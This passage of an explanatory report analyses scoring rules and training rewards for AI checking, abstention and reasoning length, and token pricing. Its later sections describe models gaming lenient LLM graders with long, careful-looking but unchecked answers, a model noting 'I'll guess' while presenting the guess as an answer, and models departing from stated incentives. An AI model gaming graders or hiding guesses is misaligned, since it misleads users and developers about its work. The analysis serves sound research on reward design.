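|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.15** |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The system has no incentive to check if the credit for abstaining, *r*, is 0.3 or less, because it would answer whatever the check revealed, or if *r* is 0.9 or more, because it would abstain whatever the check revealed. The incentive is greatest when *r* equals the system's confidence before the check, because answering and abstaining then have the same expected reward, and any change in confidence makes one of them better.

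But a developer shouldn't always aim for that peak. Setting *r* to what abstaining is worth to the user makes the reward for checking equal to the user's benefit from the check. For the user above, *r* is 2/3 after the earlier rescaling. The reward for checking is then 0.117, a third of the earlier 0.35 because the scale has shrunk by a factor of three. Lowering *r* to 0.6 would raise the reward to 0.15, but the system would then also answer when its confidence was between 0.6 and 2/3, where this user would prefer it to abstain.

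Credit for abstaining also helps only when a check can cast doubt on an answer without pointing to a better one. On a yes-or-no question, the system can switch to the other answer, so checking is worth 0.2 even with no credit for abstaining. A credit of 0.7 would cut that to 0.1. Plain right-or-wrong marking also rewards further reasoning that has a good chance of finding a better answer.

### The strongest incentive for a single effort

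*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, identifies the best rule for an informant who makes either one fixed effort or none. The rule's graph of *G* is V-shaped, with its point at the prior, the informant's confidence before learning anything. In practice, the principal offers two bets that are equally attractive at the prior.

In the running example, one bet pays 2/3 if the answer is right, and the other pays 1 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.6, both are worth 0.4. After the check, the informant takes the first bet at 0.9, where it is worth 0.6, or the second at 0.3, where it is worth 0.7. These average 0.65, so the reward for checking is 0.25. The paper's general formula for the reward is

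*average amount by which confidence rises above the prior ÷ the larger of the prior and 1 − prior*

where a fall counts as zero. Here that is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the best abstention credit and 0.09 for the quadratic rule.

An abstention credit of 0.6 also puts the bend in *G* at the prior, but *G* is flat below it. The two bets do better because they also reward the informant for discovering that the answer is wrong. A grader has to know which answer the system rejected to use them. A developer with an answer key could make this possible in training by having the model write down its best answer and then bet for or against it.

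The best pair of bets depends only on the prior, not on how informative the check is. A principal who knows the prior can do much better than the quadratic rule, which may provide an incentive of only 0.01 where the best rule provides 0.1. The paper proves that when the principal doesn't know the prior, the quadratic rule's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible one, though that factor is as large as 32.

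*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a V-shaped rule for scoring written reviews, such as students' comments on each other's homework. A review that doesn't mention a point counts as reporting the prior and earns 0.5. If a fifth of the homeworks contain a certain mistake, a student who reports the mistake earns 1 when it is there and 0.375 when it isn't. A student who writes that there is no mistake earns 0.625 if that is true and 0 otherwise. Writing "no mistake" every time therefore averages 0.5, the same as saying nothing, even though it is right four times in five. The principal estimates the prior from how often instructors find the mistake in the same assignment.

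When a report covers several points, averaging their scores can greatly weaken the incentive to study them. Suppose an hour's study has a 10% chance of revealing the answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions, independently, and otherwise leaves each at 50–50. If the informant's score is the average of ten V-shaped scores, the study earns 0.05. If the informant instead chooses, after studying, one question to be scored on, the study earns 0.33, because it has a 65% chance of revealing at least one answer. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves that letting the informant choose is the best method in symmetric cases.

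It works because a single effort covers every question. If each question needed its own effort, the informant would stop after learning one answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) lets the informant choose which tasks to work on, and proves that one of two simple rules is always within a constant factor of the best. The first rule adds up separate scores and limits the total to the permitted range. The second pays the maximum if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

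### Paying for precision

The V-shaped rule is a poor choice when effort comes in many small steps. Once the informant's confidence has reached 0.9, a second check that would move it to 0.95 or 0.85 does not raise the expected reward, because the informant would take the same bet in both cases. Under the quadratic rule, the same check still raises the expected reward slightly, by 0.0025.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who buys evidence one piece at a time. The expert must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Every bias is equally likely at the start, and the expert can flip the coin today as often as desired, at a price of *c* per flip. When *c* is small, the number of flips the expert buys is approximately

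*√( p(1 − p) × G″(p) / 2c )*

where *p* is the coin's true chance of heads and *G″*(*p*) measures how sharply *G* curves there. A rule therefore buys more precision wherever its *G* is more curved. The formula also shows how quickly precision becomes expensive. Halving the expert's average error takes four times as many flips, and to make those worthwhile the principal has to multiply the payments by sixteen.

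Neyman and colleagues use this relationship to compare rules that pay a perfectly informed expert the same amount on average. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, leads to an average error 3% larger than under the best possible rule. The error is 10% larger under the quadratic rule and 17% larger under the spherical rule. Because error falls so slowly as pay rises, a principal using the quadratic rule would need to pay about 50% more to match the best rule's precision. This gap is still much smaller than in the single-check example, where the quadratic rule gave about a third of the best incentive.

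### What a contract has to pay

In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) set no upper limit on payments and look for the cheapest way to get the informant to make the effort. The informant chooses from a menu of contracts, each specifying a nonnegative payment for every outcome. The choice reveals what the informant believes, so any such menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. This holds even when the informant also acts on the information, like a marketing firm that can survey customers before designing a campaign and earns a fee based on sales.

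When the informant only has to find out and report, the cheapest menu has one bet for each outcome, and each bet pays in inverse proportion to that outcome's prior probability. If the check in the running example costs 0.1, one bet pays 0.27 if the answer is right and the other pays 0.40 if it is wrong. These are the two earlier bets scaled down to 40%. An informant who checks earns 0.26 on average. The principal can't offer less, because an informant can earn 0.16 by picking a bet without checking, and checking must add at least its cost of 0.1.

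The principal therefore pays the informant 2.6 times what the check costs the informant. A user who gains 0.35 from the check keeps 0.09 after paying 0.26. If the check cost 0.2, a user who could do it personally would still gain from it, but one who needed an informant would have to pay 0.52, which is more than the check is worth. Some checks whose benefits exceed their costs don't get done because the informant's effort is hidden.

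To set these payments, the principal has to know what the check costs and how informative it is. Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, study a principal who starts out knowing neither and learns by offering different rules over many rounds. With their method, getting twice as close to the best rule takes about four times as many rounds.

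All these results assume that the informant cares only about the average payment. In November 2026, Liu and Saona studied an informant who also dislikes risk, for whom the quadratic rule may not be proper. In the first example, an analyst who believed 0.75 could earn 0.94 or 0.44 by reporting honestly, and a sufficiently cautious one would report 0.5 to get a certain 0.75. Liu and Saona derive payments that make honest reporting optimal again when the principal knows how risk-averse the informant is. The best rule still has its bend at the prior.

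Risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to learn. In one example, a check moves the informant's confidence from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, and the informant earns 1 for naming the right outcome. The check is worth 0.25 to an informant who ignores risk and 0.263 to a moderately cautious one, who also values a more predictable payment. The value falls towards zero for extremely cautious informants, because they care only about the worst case, and they might still earn nothing after checking.

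### How far a trained model resembles a hired informant

Rewards shape what a model does, so the comparison holds in one important respect. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common if it earned more reward than the alternatives the model tried. If attempts that include a check score higher on average, the model will learn to check more often, whether or not it wants anything. The formulas above therefore predict what a reward will encourage. This kind of training usually aims to raise the average reward, so the results for informants who ignore risk are the natural ones to apply.

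An analyst gives up time and money to do research, but a model loses nothing by using more tokens unless there is a length penalty or a token budget. Without either, *c* is zero, and any positive reward for checking should eventually be enough. The size of the reward still matters in practice because scores vary a lot between attempts, which makes a small average advantage harder for training to pick up. In the running example, checking has no advantage when the abstention credit is 0.3 or less.

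A company that runs a model does have a private cost. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the user is the principal and the provider is the agent, who chooses among models that are more or less expensive to run. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds the number of tokens as a second hidden choice and has the user pay the agent a share of the result's value. In the running example, a check costs 0.1 and benefits the user by 0.35, so a provider would need at least 29% of that benefit for the check to be worth running.

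Effort is also easier to observe in training, because a developer can count a model's tokens and read its tool calls, while the investor can't watch the analyst work. But the developer can't easily tell whether the tokens improved the answer, and rewarding length alone would encourage padding. Graders have a similar weakness. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic graders on answers with every other sentence deleted and on answers with meaningless filler added. Language models used as judges agreed with human ratings better than the other graders did, but were vulnerable to manipulations that added no information. A model trained against such a judge may get as much reward for impressing the judge as for being right.

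Another difficulty is that developers usually apply one rule to a whole set of questions, and the model's initial confidence varies widely across them. Suppose each check moves confidence up or down by 0.3 with equal chance. The table shows the reward for checking under three abstention credits and under the quadratic rule.

| Confidence before checking | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | Quadratic rule |
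|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.09 |

Each credit works well for one kind of question and poorly or not at all for the others. The quadratic rule is never the best for a particular question, but it rewards every check and has the highest average. It requires the model to state a probability instead of just answering or abstaining. A developer who prefers simple credits could group the questions by how often the model gets them right on a quick attempt and give each group its own credit, much as Lu and colleagues set a prior for each assignment.

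In all these models, the informant actually receives the payment. Promising a language model a reward in its prompt is different, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model could either keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to learn which option was unsafe for its partner. If the team succeeded, the model received a share of a reward of 1, so investigating was worthwhile only if that share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when the share was 0.05 below this break-even point and always did when it was 0.05 above. It responded to stated payoffs much better than the small open models described earlier did, perhaps because the prompt reduced the problem to one comparison between two actions.

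Claude Fable 5 investigated in 98% of the cases where doing so lost it reward, although it could always tell which action earned more. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 46% of those cases. In their visible explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe. A principal might welcome such an informant, but couldn't rely on small changes in reward to control how much it investigates. This tendency also wasn't fixed. When the models played the whole game with each other, under a different division of rewards, Fable 5 investigated 56% of the time when investigating was free and only 6% when the fee was 0.15.

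In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that an incentive is real only if it changes what the model can do or what it receives. In 240 runs on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on two models' success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, but this doesn't establish that either model worked harder to earn those resources.

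## What do current training rewards teach models about effort and abstention?

A reward in training changes the model itself, whereas a reward promised in a prompt may have no effect. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as math problems with known results or programming tasks with tests to pass. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a grader scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Under GRPO, a widely used method, "better" means above the average score for that question, so a question on which every attempt scores the same has no effect.

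Training rewards usually depend only on the final answer, so developers who want to directly encourage or discourage longer reasoning, checking or abstaining have to add a term for that behavior.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model guesses right 5% of the time on some question, guessing earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training favours guessing.

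Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why models keep confidently stating plausible falsehoods. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but developers want high scores on well-known tests, and most of those tests mark an abstention as wrong.

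"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveyed ten influential tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

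Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini ahead, but GPT-5-mini leads by −0.05 to −0.56 when the score is the fraction right minus the fraction wrong.

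Kalai and his co-authors propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. A target of 0 is given as an instruction to make a best guess. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas under a hidden penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the penalty's size.

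In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows SimpleQA results without and with this safeguard.

| Model | Right answers, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
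|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who counted only right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models. Subtracting wrong answers from the score would reverse that decision, whether or not the prompt states the scoring rule. Stating the rule makes a difference when errors carry no penalty, because it leads a model that usually abstains to guess instead. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, its share of right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

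None of this involved training a model, so the claim that test scores shape trained behaviour rests on an inference about how developers work. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *TruthRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a right-or-wrong reward and tested it on four sets of factual questions without access to documents. Right answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6%, wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6%, and abstentions fell from 15.9% to 0.8%. The model had learned to guess instead of abstaining, and most of the extra guesses were wrong.

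Arora and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single task. Their Minesweeper model rewarded only for winning made most of its fatal moves in the second half of the game, when a win was often unlikely and avoiding a mine brought no reward by itself. A model also rewarded for surviving hit far fewer mines at that stage.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala (2025) argues that scoring "I don't know" like an error destroys calibration. This is consistent with GPT-4 being well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But that training changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show whether the treatment of abstentions caused the decline.

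### Have the tests changed?

Some tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the factual-recall test described earlier, cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason to penalise wrong guesses. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and sets a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at a confidence of 0.8 or more. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they abstain as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that hiding the scoring rule is closer to ordinary use in one respect, since users rarely state a confidence threshold.

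Leaderboards that combine many tests have changed less. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index included AA-Omniscience, but also GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In version 5.0, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%.

With those weights, a model can lose index points by replacing abstentions with right answers. The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so it rises when abstentions fall and the number of errors stays the same. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned abstentions into right answers on one percentage point of its responses, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14. A penalty for each wrong answer, as in the net score, doesn't have this problem.

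### Paying for "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues' alternative reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose eight attempts at a question include one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers. The average reward is −0.63, so the abstention is better than average and training makes abstaining more likely. With four right answers, one abstention and three wrong ones, the average is 0.13 and training makes abstaining less likely. Training therefore favors abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is consistent with the reward's implied threshold of answering only when confidence is above 0.5.

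They also tried other rewards for abstaining on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered questions using retrieved documents. A reward of −1 treats abstaining as an error.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

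The model's behavior roughly matched what the thresholds predict. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the removed answers would have been right, which falls between the two thresholds as expected. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed answers that were right only about 13% of the time, which suggests that the model trained with the −0.5 reward was still guessing more than that reward justified. These percentages are approximate because they compare separate training runs.

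Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. For a user who values an abstention at 0.5, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0 (51.6 versus 49.2).

The effect also depends heavily on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards for right and wrong answers on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

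| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, even a random guess among four options does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, Qwen became steadily more cautious, while Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Before training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the option to abstain, a better net score than after training with a reward of 0. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this gap and other differences of several points could be due to chance.

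On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The researchers therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong. Without that first step, reinforcement learning produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. If a right answer counts as 1 and an abstention as 0, the model that learned to abstain is better only for a user who counts a wrong answer as worse than −3.9.

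### Why training can end in constant abstention

Granite's jump to 100% is an example of the collapse that Arora and colleagues set out to prevent. They studied it in mazes where a small network could either reach the goal or walk to a nearby safe square. With a standard training method, a reward of 0.1 for the safe square was too small to teach the network to use it. At 0.2, the network solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every reward they tried of 0.3 or more, it learned to walk to the safe square every time.

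Early in training, the network solves few mazes, so the safe square is the better choice on average. The network then goes there more often and gets less practice at solving mazes. Once it chooses the safe square almost every time, it learns almost nothing more, like the stopping policies described earlier that always or never stopped.

Standard training maximises *S* + *rF*, where *S* is the chance of success on a question, *F* the chance of taking the fallback and *r* what the fallback earns. Arora and colleagues maximise this instead, where *E* is the chance of an error:

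*(1 − r) log S + r log(1 − E)*

The first term falls without limit as successes become rare, so training still strongly pushes a model that always takes the fallback to try answering. The change also alters the best policy. Suppose a share *q* of the model's attempts at a question would be right, and *q* is below *r*. Under the standard objective, the model should never attempt the question. The new objective is highest when the model attempts it (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*) of the time, which is 22% when *r* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1. This may partly explain why their most cautious mathematics model still answered too often for a fallback worth 0.8, as described earlier.

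The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's score for abstaining on the right questions rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.59.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer can also reward the confidence that a model states. Under a method called RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

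*correct − (correct − q)²*

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong one at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one at zero confidence earns 0. The second term is the quadratic rule from the previous section, so the model does best by stating its true confidence *p*, and its average reward is then *p*².

Without the first term, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Kalai and colleagues criticise the calibration measure in Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason, since a model that was always wrong and always reported zero confidence would score perfectly. RLCR also rewards checking. In the running example, a check moves confidence from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, which raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.45.

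RLCR leaves the decision to abstain until later, when a developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer. Arora and colleagues report that, on two small models, their own method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR across the whole range of thresholds. Stated confidence is also hard to use in a task such as Minesweeper, where the model makes many moves and each affects the next.

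### Charging for length

None of these rewards gives a model a reason to stop thinking. The most direct way to supply one is a length penalty:

*reward = correctness − c × number of tokens*

A training reward can measure how much extra computation improves an answer, minus a penalty for the computation used. An early application of rational metareasoning to language models used a reward of this general kind to penalise unnecessary reasoning. Three models trained with it generated 20% to 37% fewer tokens than with standard prompting and training methods for step-by-step reasoning, and did about as well on the tasks.

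The result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time with 500 tokens and 97% with 8,000, and a hard question 5% of the time with 500 tokens and 30% with 8,000. The table shows the average rewards for short and long attempts.

| Reward | Easy question, brief / long | Hard question, brief / long |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 / **0.97** | 0.05 / **0.30** |
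| 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | **0.94** / 0.81 | 0.04 / **0.14** |
| 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | **0.93** / 0.57 | **0.03** / −0.10 |

With the smaller penalty, the model should answer the easy question briefly and work on the hard one, but with the larger penalty it should give up on the hard one. Giving up is the right decision if saving 1,000 tokens is really worth a twentieth as much as a right answer, but a mistake if the developer chose the 0.05 penalty only to shorten answers to easy questions.

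Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, object that a uniform length penalty puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. Under the theory, this is not a defect, because each token takes the same computation whatever the question, and only its benefit varies. A stronger objection is that the penalty could teach a model to give up on questions it would have solved after more training. If a model makes eight attempts at a hard question and all of them fail, their rewards differ only because of length, so the shortest attempt gets the highest reward. This risk is inferred from the reward, and the experiments so far are more reassuring. Kassenaar and colleagues cite several studies in which penalising length shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy.

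Many of those studies instead used a discount, which multiplies the reward for a right answer by a number slightly below 1 for every token. Wrong answers score 0 at any length, so failing quickly earns no reward. But on easy questions, the discount makes training put as much weight on trimming a few tokens as on getting the answer right. GRPO usually divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores for that question, so two right answers that score 0.99 and 0.97 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as a right answer and a wrong one would. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division.

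Training can also make answers longer even when it doesn't reward length. The original form of GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer across all its tokens, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Kassenaar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes steadily longer wrong answers to this effect. Some of the overthinking that length penalties suppress may therefore come from the training method rather than from any benefit of long reasoning.

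A penalty can depend on difficulty in several ways. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, GRPO-LEAD compares an answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same question, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage when the others are long too. It also gives more weight to difficult questions. For questions with missing information, Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised only the reasoning after the model had noticed the gap.

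### Training a model to choose its own effort

Kassenaar and colleagues train the model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes, NoThink, Short or Long. The reward for a right answer starts at 1.3 in NoThink and 1.2 in Short and falls with every token. In Long, a right answer gets 1 at any length. A wrong answer gets 0 in every mode. Right answers of up to about 800 tokens get the highest reward in NoThink, those from there to about 3,000 tokens in Short, and longer ones in Long.

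For the questions in the table above, a 500-token NoThink attempt would earn about 1.14 on the easy question, compared with 0.97 for an 8,000-token Long attempt. On the hard question, NoThink would earn 0.06 and Long 0.30. The model should therefore choose the right mode in both cases. But the reward doesn't encourage it to give up on a question it can't solve, because a failure after 8,000 tokens is penalized no more than one after 500.

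Rewards alone did not keep the three modes distinct. If one mode has a small early advantage, the model chooses it more often, gets more practice with it and uses the others less. To counter this, the researchers made the model try every mode early in training and added a small correction that favoured neglected modes. A model can also choose Short and then reason at length, so they marked a NoThink answer as wrong if it ran past 1,024 tokens and a Short answer as wrong if it ran past 3,000.

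They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and compared it with the original.

| Test | Change in average length |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | −76% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | −41% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | −12% |

Accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original model. Part of the savings came from matching the mode to the problem's difficulty. The model used NoThink mostly for the easiest problems and Long mostly for the hardest, although it was never given the difficulty ratings. Models restricted to one mode would have needed about 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

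An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Successful solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and more tokens didn't solve the rest. Since a longer budget didn't help on any question, the model settled on a single mode. A model can learn to match its effort to the question only if its training questions differ in how much extra effort helps. The results come from one small model and one subject, and the token limits would need resetting for other tasks.

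### When the grader can be fooled

A reward for right answers gives a model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Arora and colleagues give examples in which a model trained this way wrote "I'll guess" in its reasoning and then gave the guess as its answer. A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model guessed it or worked it out.

The problem is worse when the grader judges answers by their appearance. Many tests use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding length and confidence will push a model towards detailed fabrication.

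Suppose a model is right half the time, and the grader passes 10% of its wrong answers if they are short and 30% if they come with a long, careful-looking explanation. A short answer then earns 0.55 on average. Running a real check that raises the chance of being right to 60%, and then answering briefly, earns 0.64. Skipping the check and adding the explanation earns 0.65. The model could do both, but the reward for checking has fallen, because

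*reward for checking = gain in accuracy × share of wrong answers that the grader catches*

The check is worth 0.09 when the grader catches 90% of errors and 0.07 when it catches 70%. If training penalizes tokens and the check uses more tokens than the explanation, the model may learn to skip the check and write only the explanation.

A lenient grader also weakens the incentive to abstain. Under Wei and colleagues' main reward, a model should answer when its chance of being correct is above 0.5. If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers, a wrong answer loses only 0.4 on average and this threshold falls to 0.29. If the grader passes half of them, the model should never abstain.

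These figures are illustrative, and the effect on trained models is an inference from the reward. Developers can check for this effect by having other graders score the finished model. Wei and colleagues did this with three language models as judges, and their model's net score stayed between 36 and 40, so its gains don't seem to depend on one particular judge. This comparison would not reveal a weakness that all three judges share, but people could find it by checking a sample of the answers.

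## Does the way a system is paid for reward too much thinking or too little?

Training rewards shape a model before its release. After release, the provider still sets the default effort, decides which model handles each request, and can lengthen or shorten answers through hidden instructions. How the provider charges affects which of these choices are profitable. It can charge per token, charge a flat subscription, charge only for successful results, or offer the system free.

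If a provider charges $40 per million tokens, 25% above its cost, an extra 2,000 tokens of reasoning bring in 8 cents from a customer who pays by the token and cost the provider 6.4 cents. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user, the extra reasoning is worth its cost when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 6.4 percentage points. The table shows the provider's gain or loss, in cents, when the reasoning adds 10 points (worthwhile) and when it adds 3 points (not worthwhile).

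| How the user pays | Reasoning adds 10 points | Reasoning adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Flat subscription | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Free use | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| 60 cents per right answer | −0.4 | −4.6 |
| $1 per right answer | +3.6 | −3.4 |

A provider that charges by the token makes money on extra reasoning, and one that charges a flat fee or nothing loses money on it, whether or not the reasoning helps. If the provider is paid by result, its gain depends on how much the reasoning improves the answers, but a low fee still leads to too little reasoning. At 60 cents per right answer, the provider would skip a step that costs 6.4 cents and is worth 10 cents to the user, because the step would raise its expected fees by less than 6.4 cents.

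These are only the immediate gains and losses. A subscriber who gets bad answers may cancel, and a developer who gets large bills may switch providers. The calculations also leave out waiting time, which makes extra reasoning less attractive to the user under every payment arrangement.

### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same prices for their newest flagship models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI also charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

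A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The table compares what Willison's pelican drawings, described earlier, cost with each model.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents | 11.55 cents |
| Xhigh | 33.85 cents | 17.70 cents |
| Max | 63.21 cents | 88.71 cents |

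At the max setting, the newer model's drawing cost 40% more than the older model's. If nearly all of the charge was for output, the newer model used about 22,000 tokens and the older one about 13,000. One drawing per setting can't establish a trend, but a customer who compared only the price lists would have expected the newer model to cost less at every setting.

Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which doubles both prices and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. If a 20,000-token answer normally takes five minutes, fast mode could deliver it in two for an extra 80 cents. That is worthwhile for a user who values the time saved at more than $16 an hour.

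### Why a provider might sell too much computation

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which providers charge for computation and choose how much of it to use. In its opening example, provider A can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. The provider charges 25% above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

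| | 70% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's net gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Total welfare | **$1.15** | $0.80 |

The extra 20 points are worth $0.40 to the user, but A spends $0.75 to produce them. Total welfare, the user's net gain plus the provider's profit, therefore falls from $1.15 to $0.80. A's profit still quadruples, because its markup is a percentage of a larger bill.

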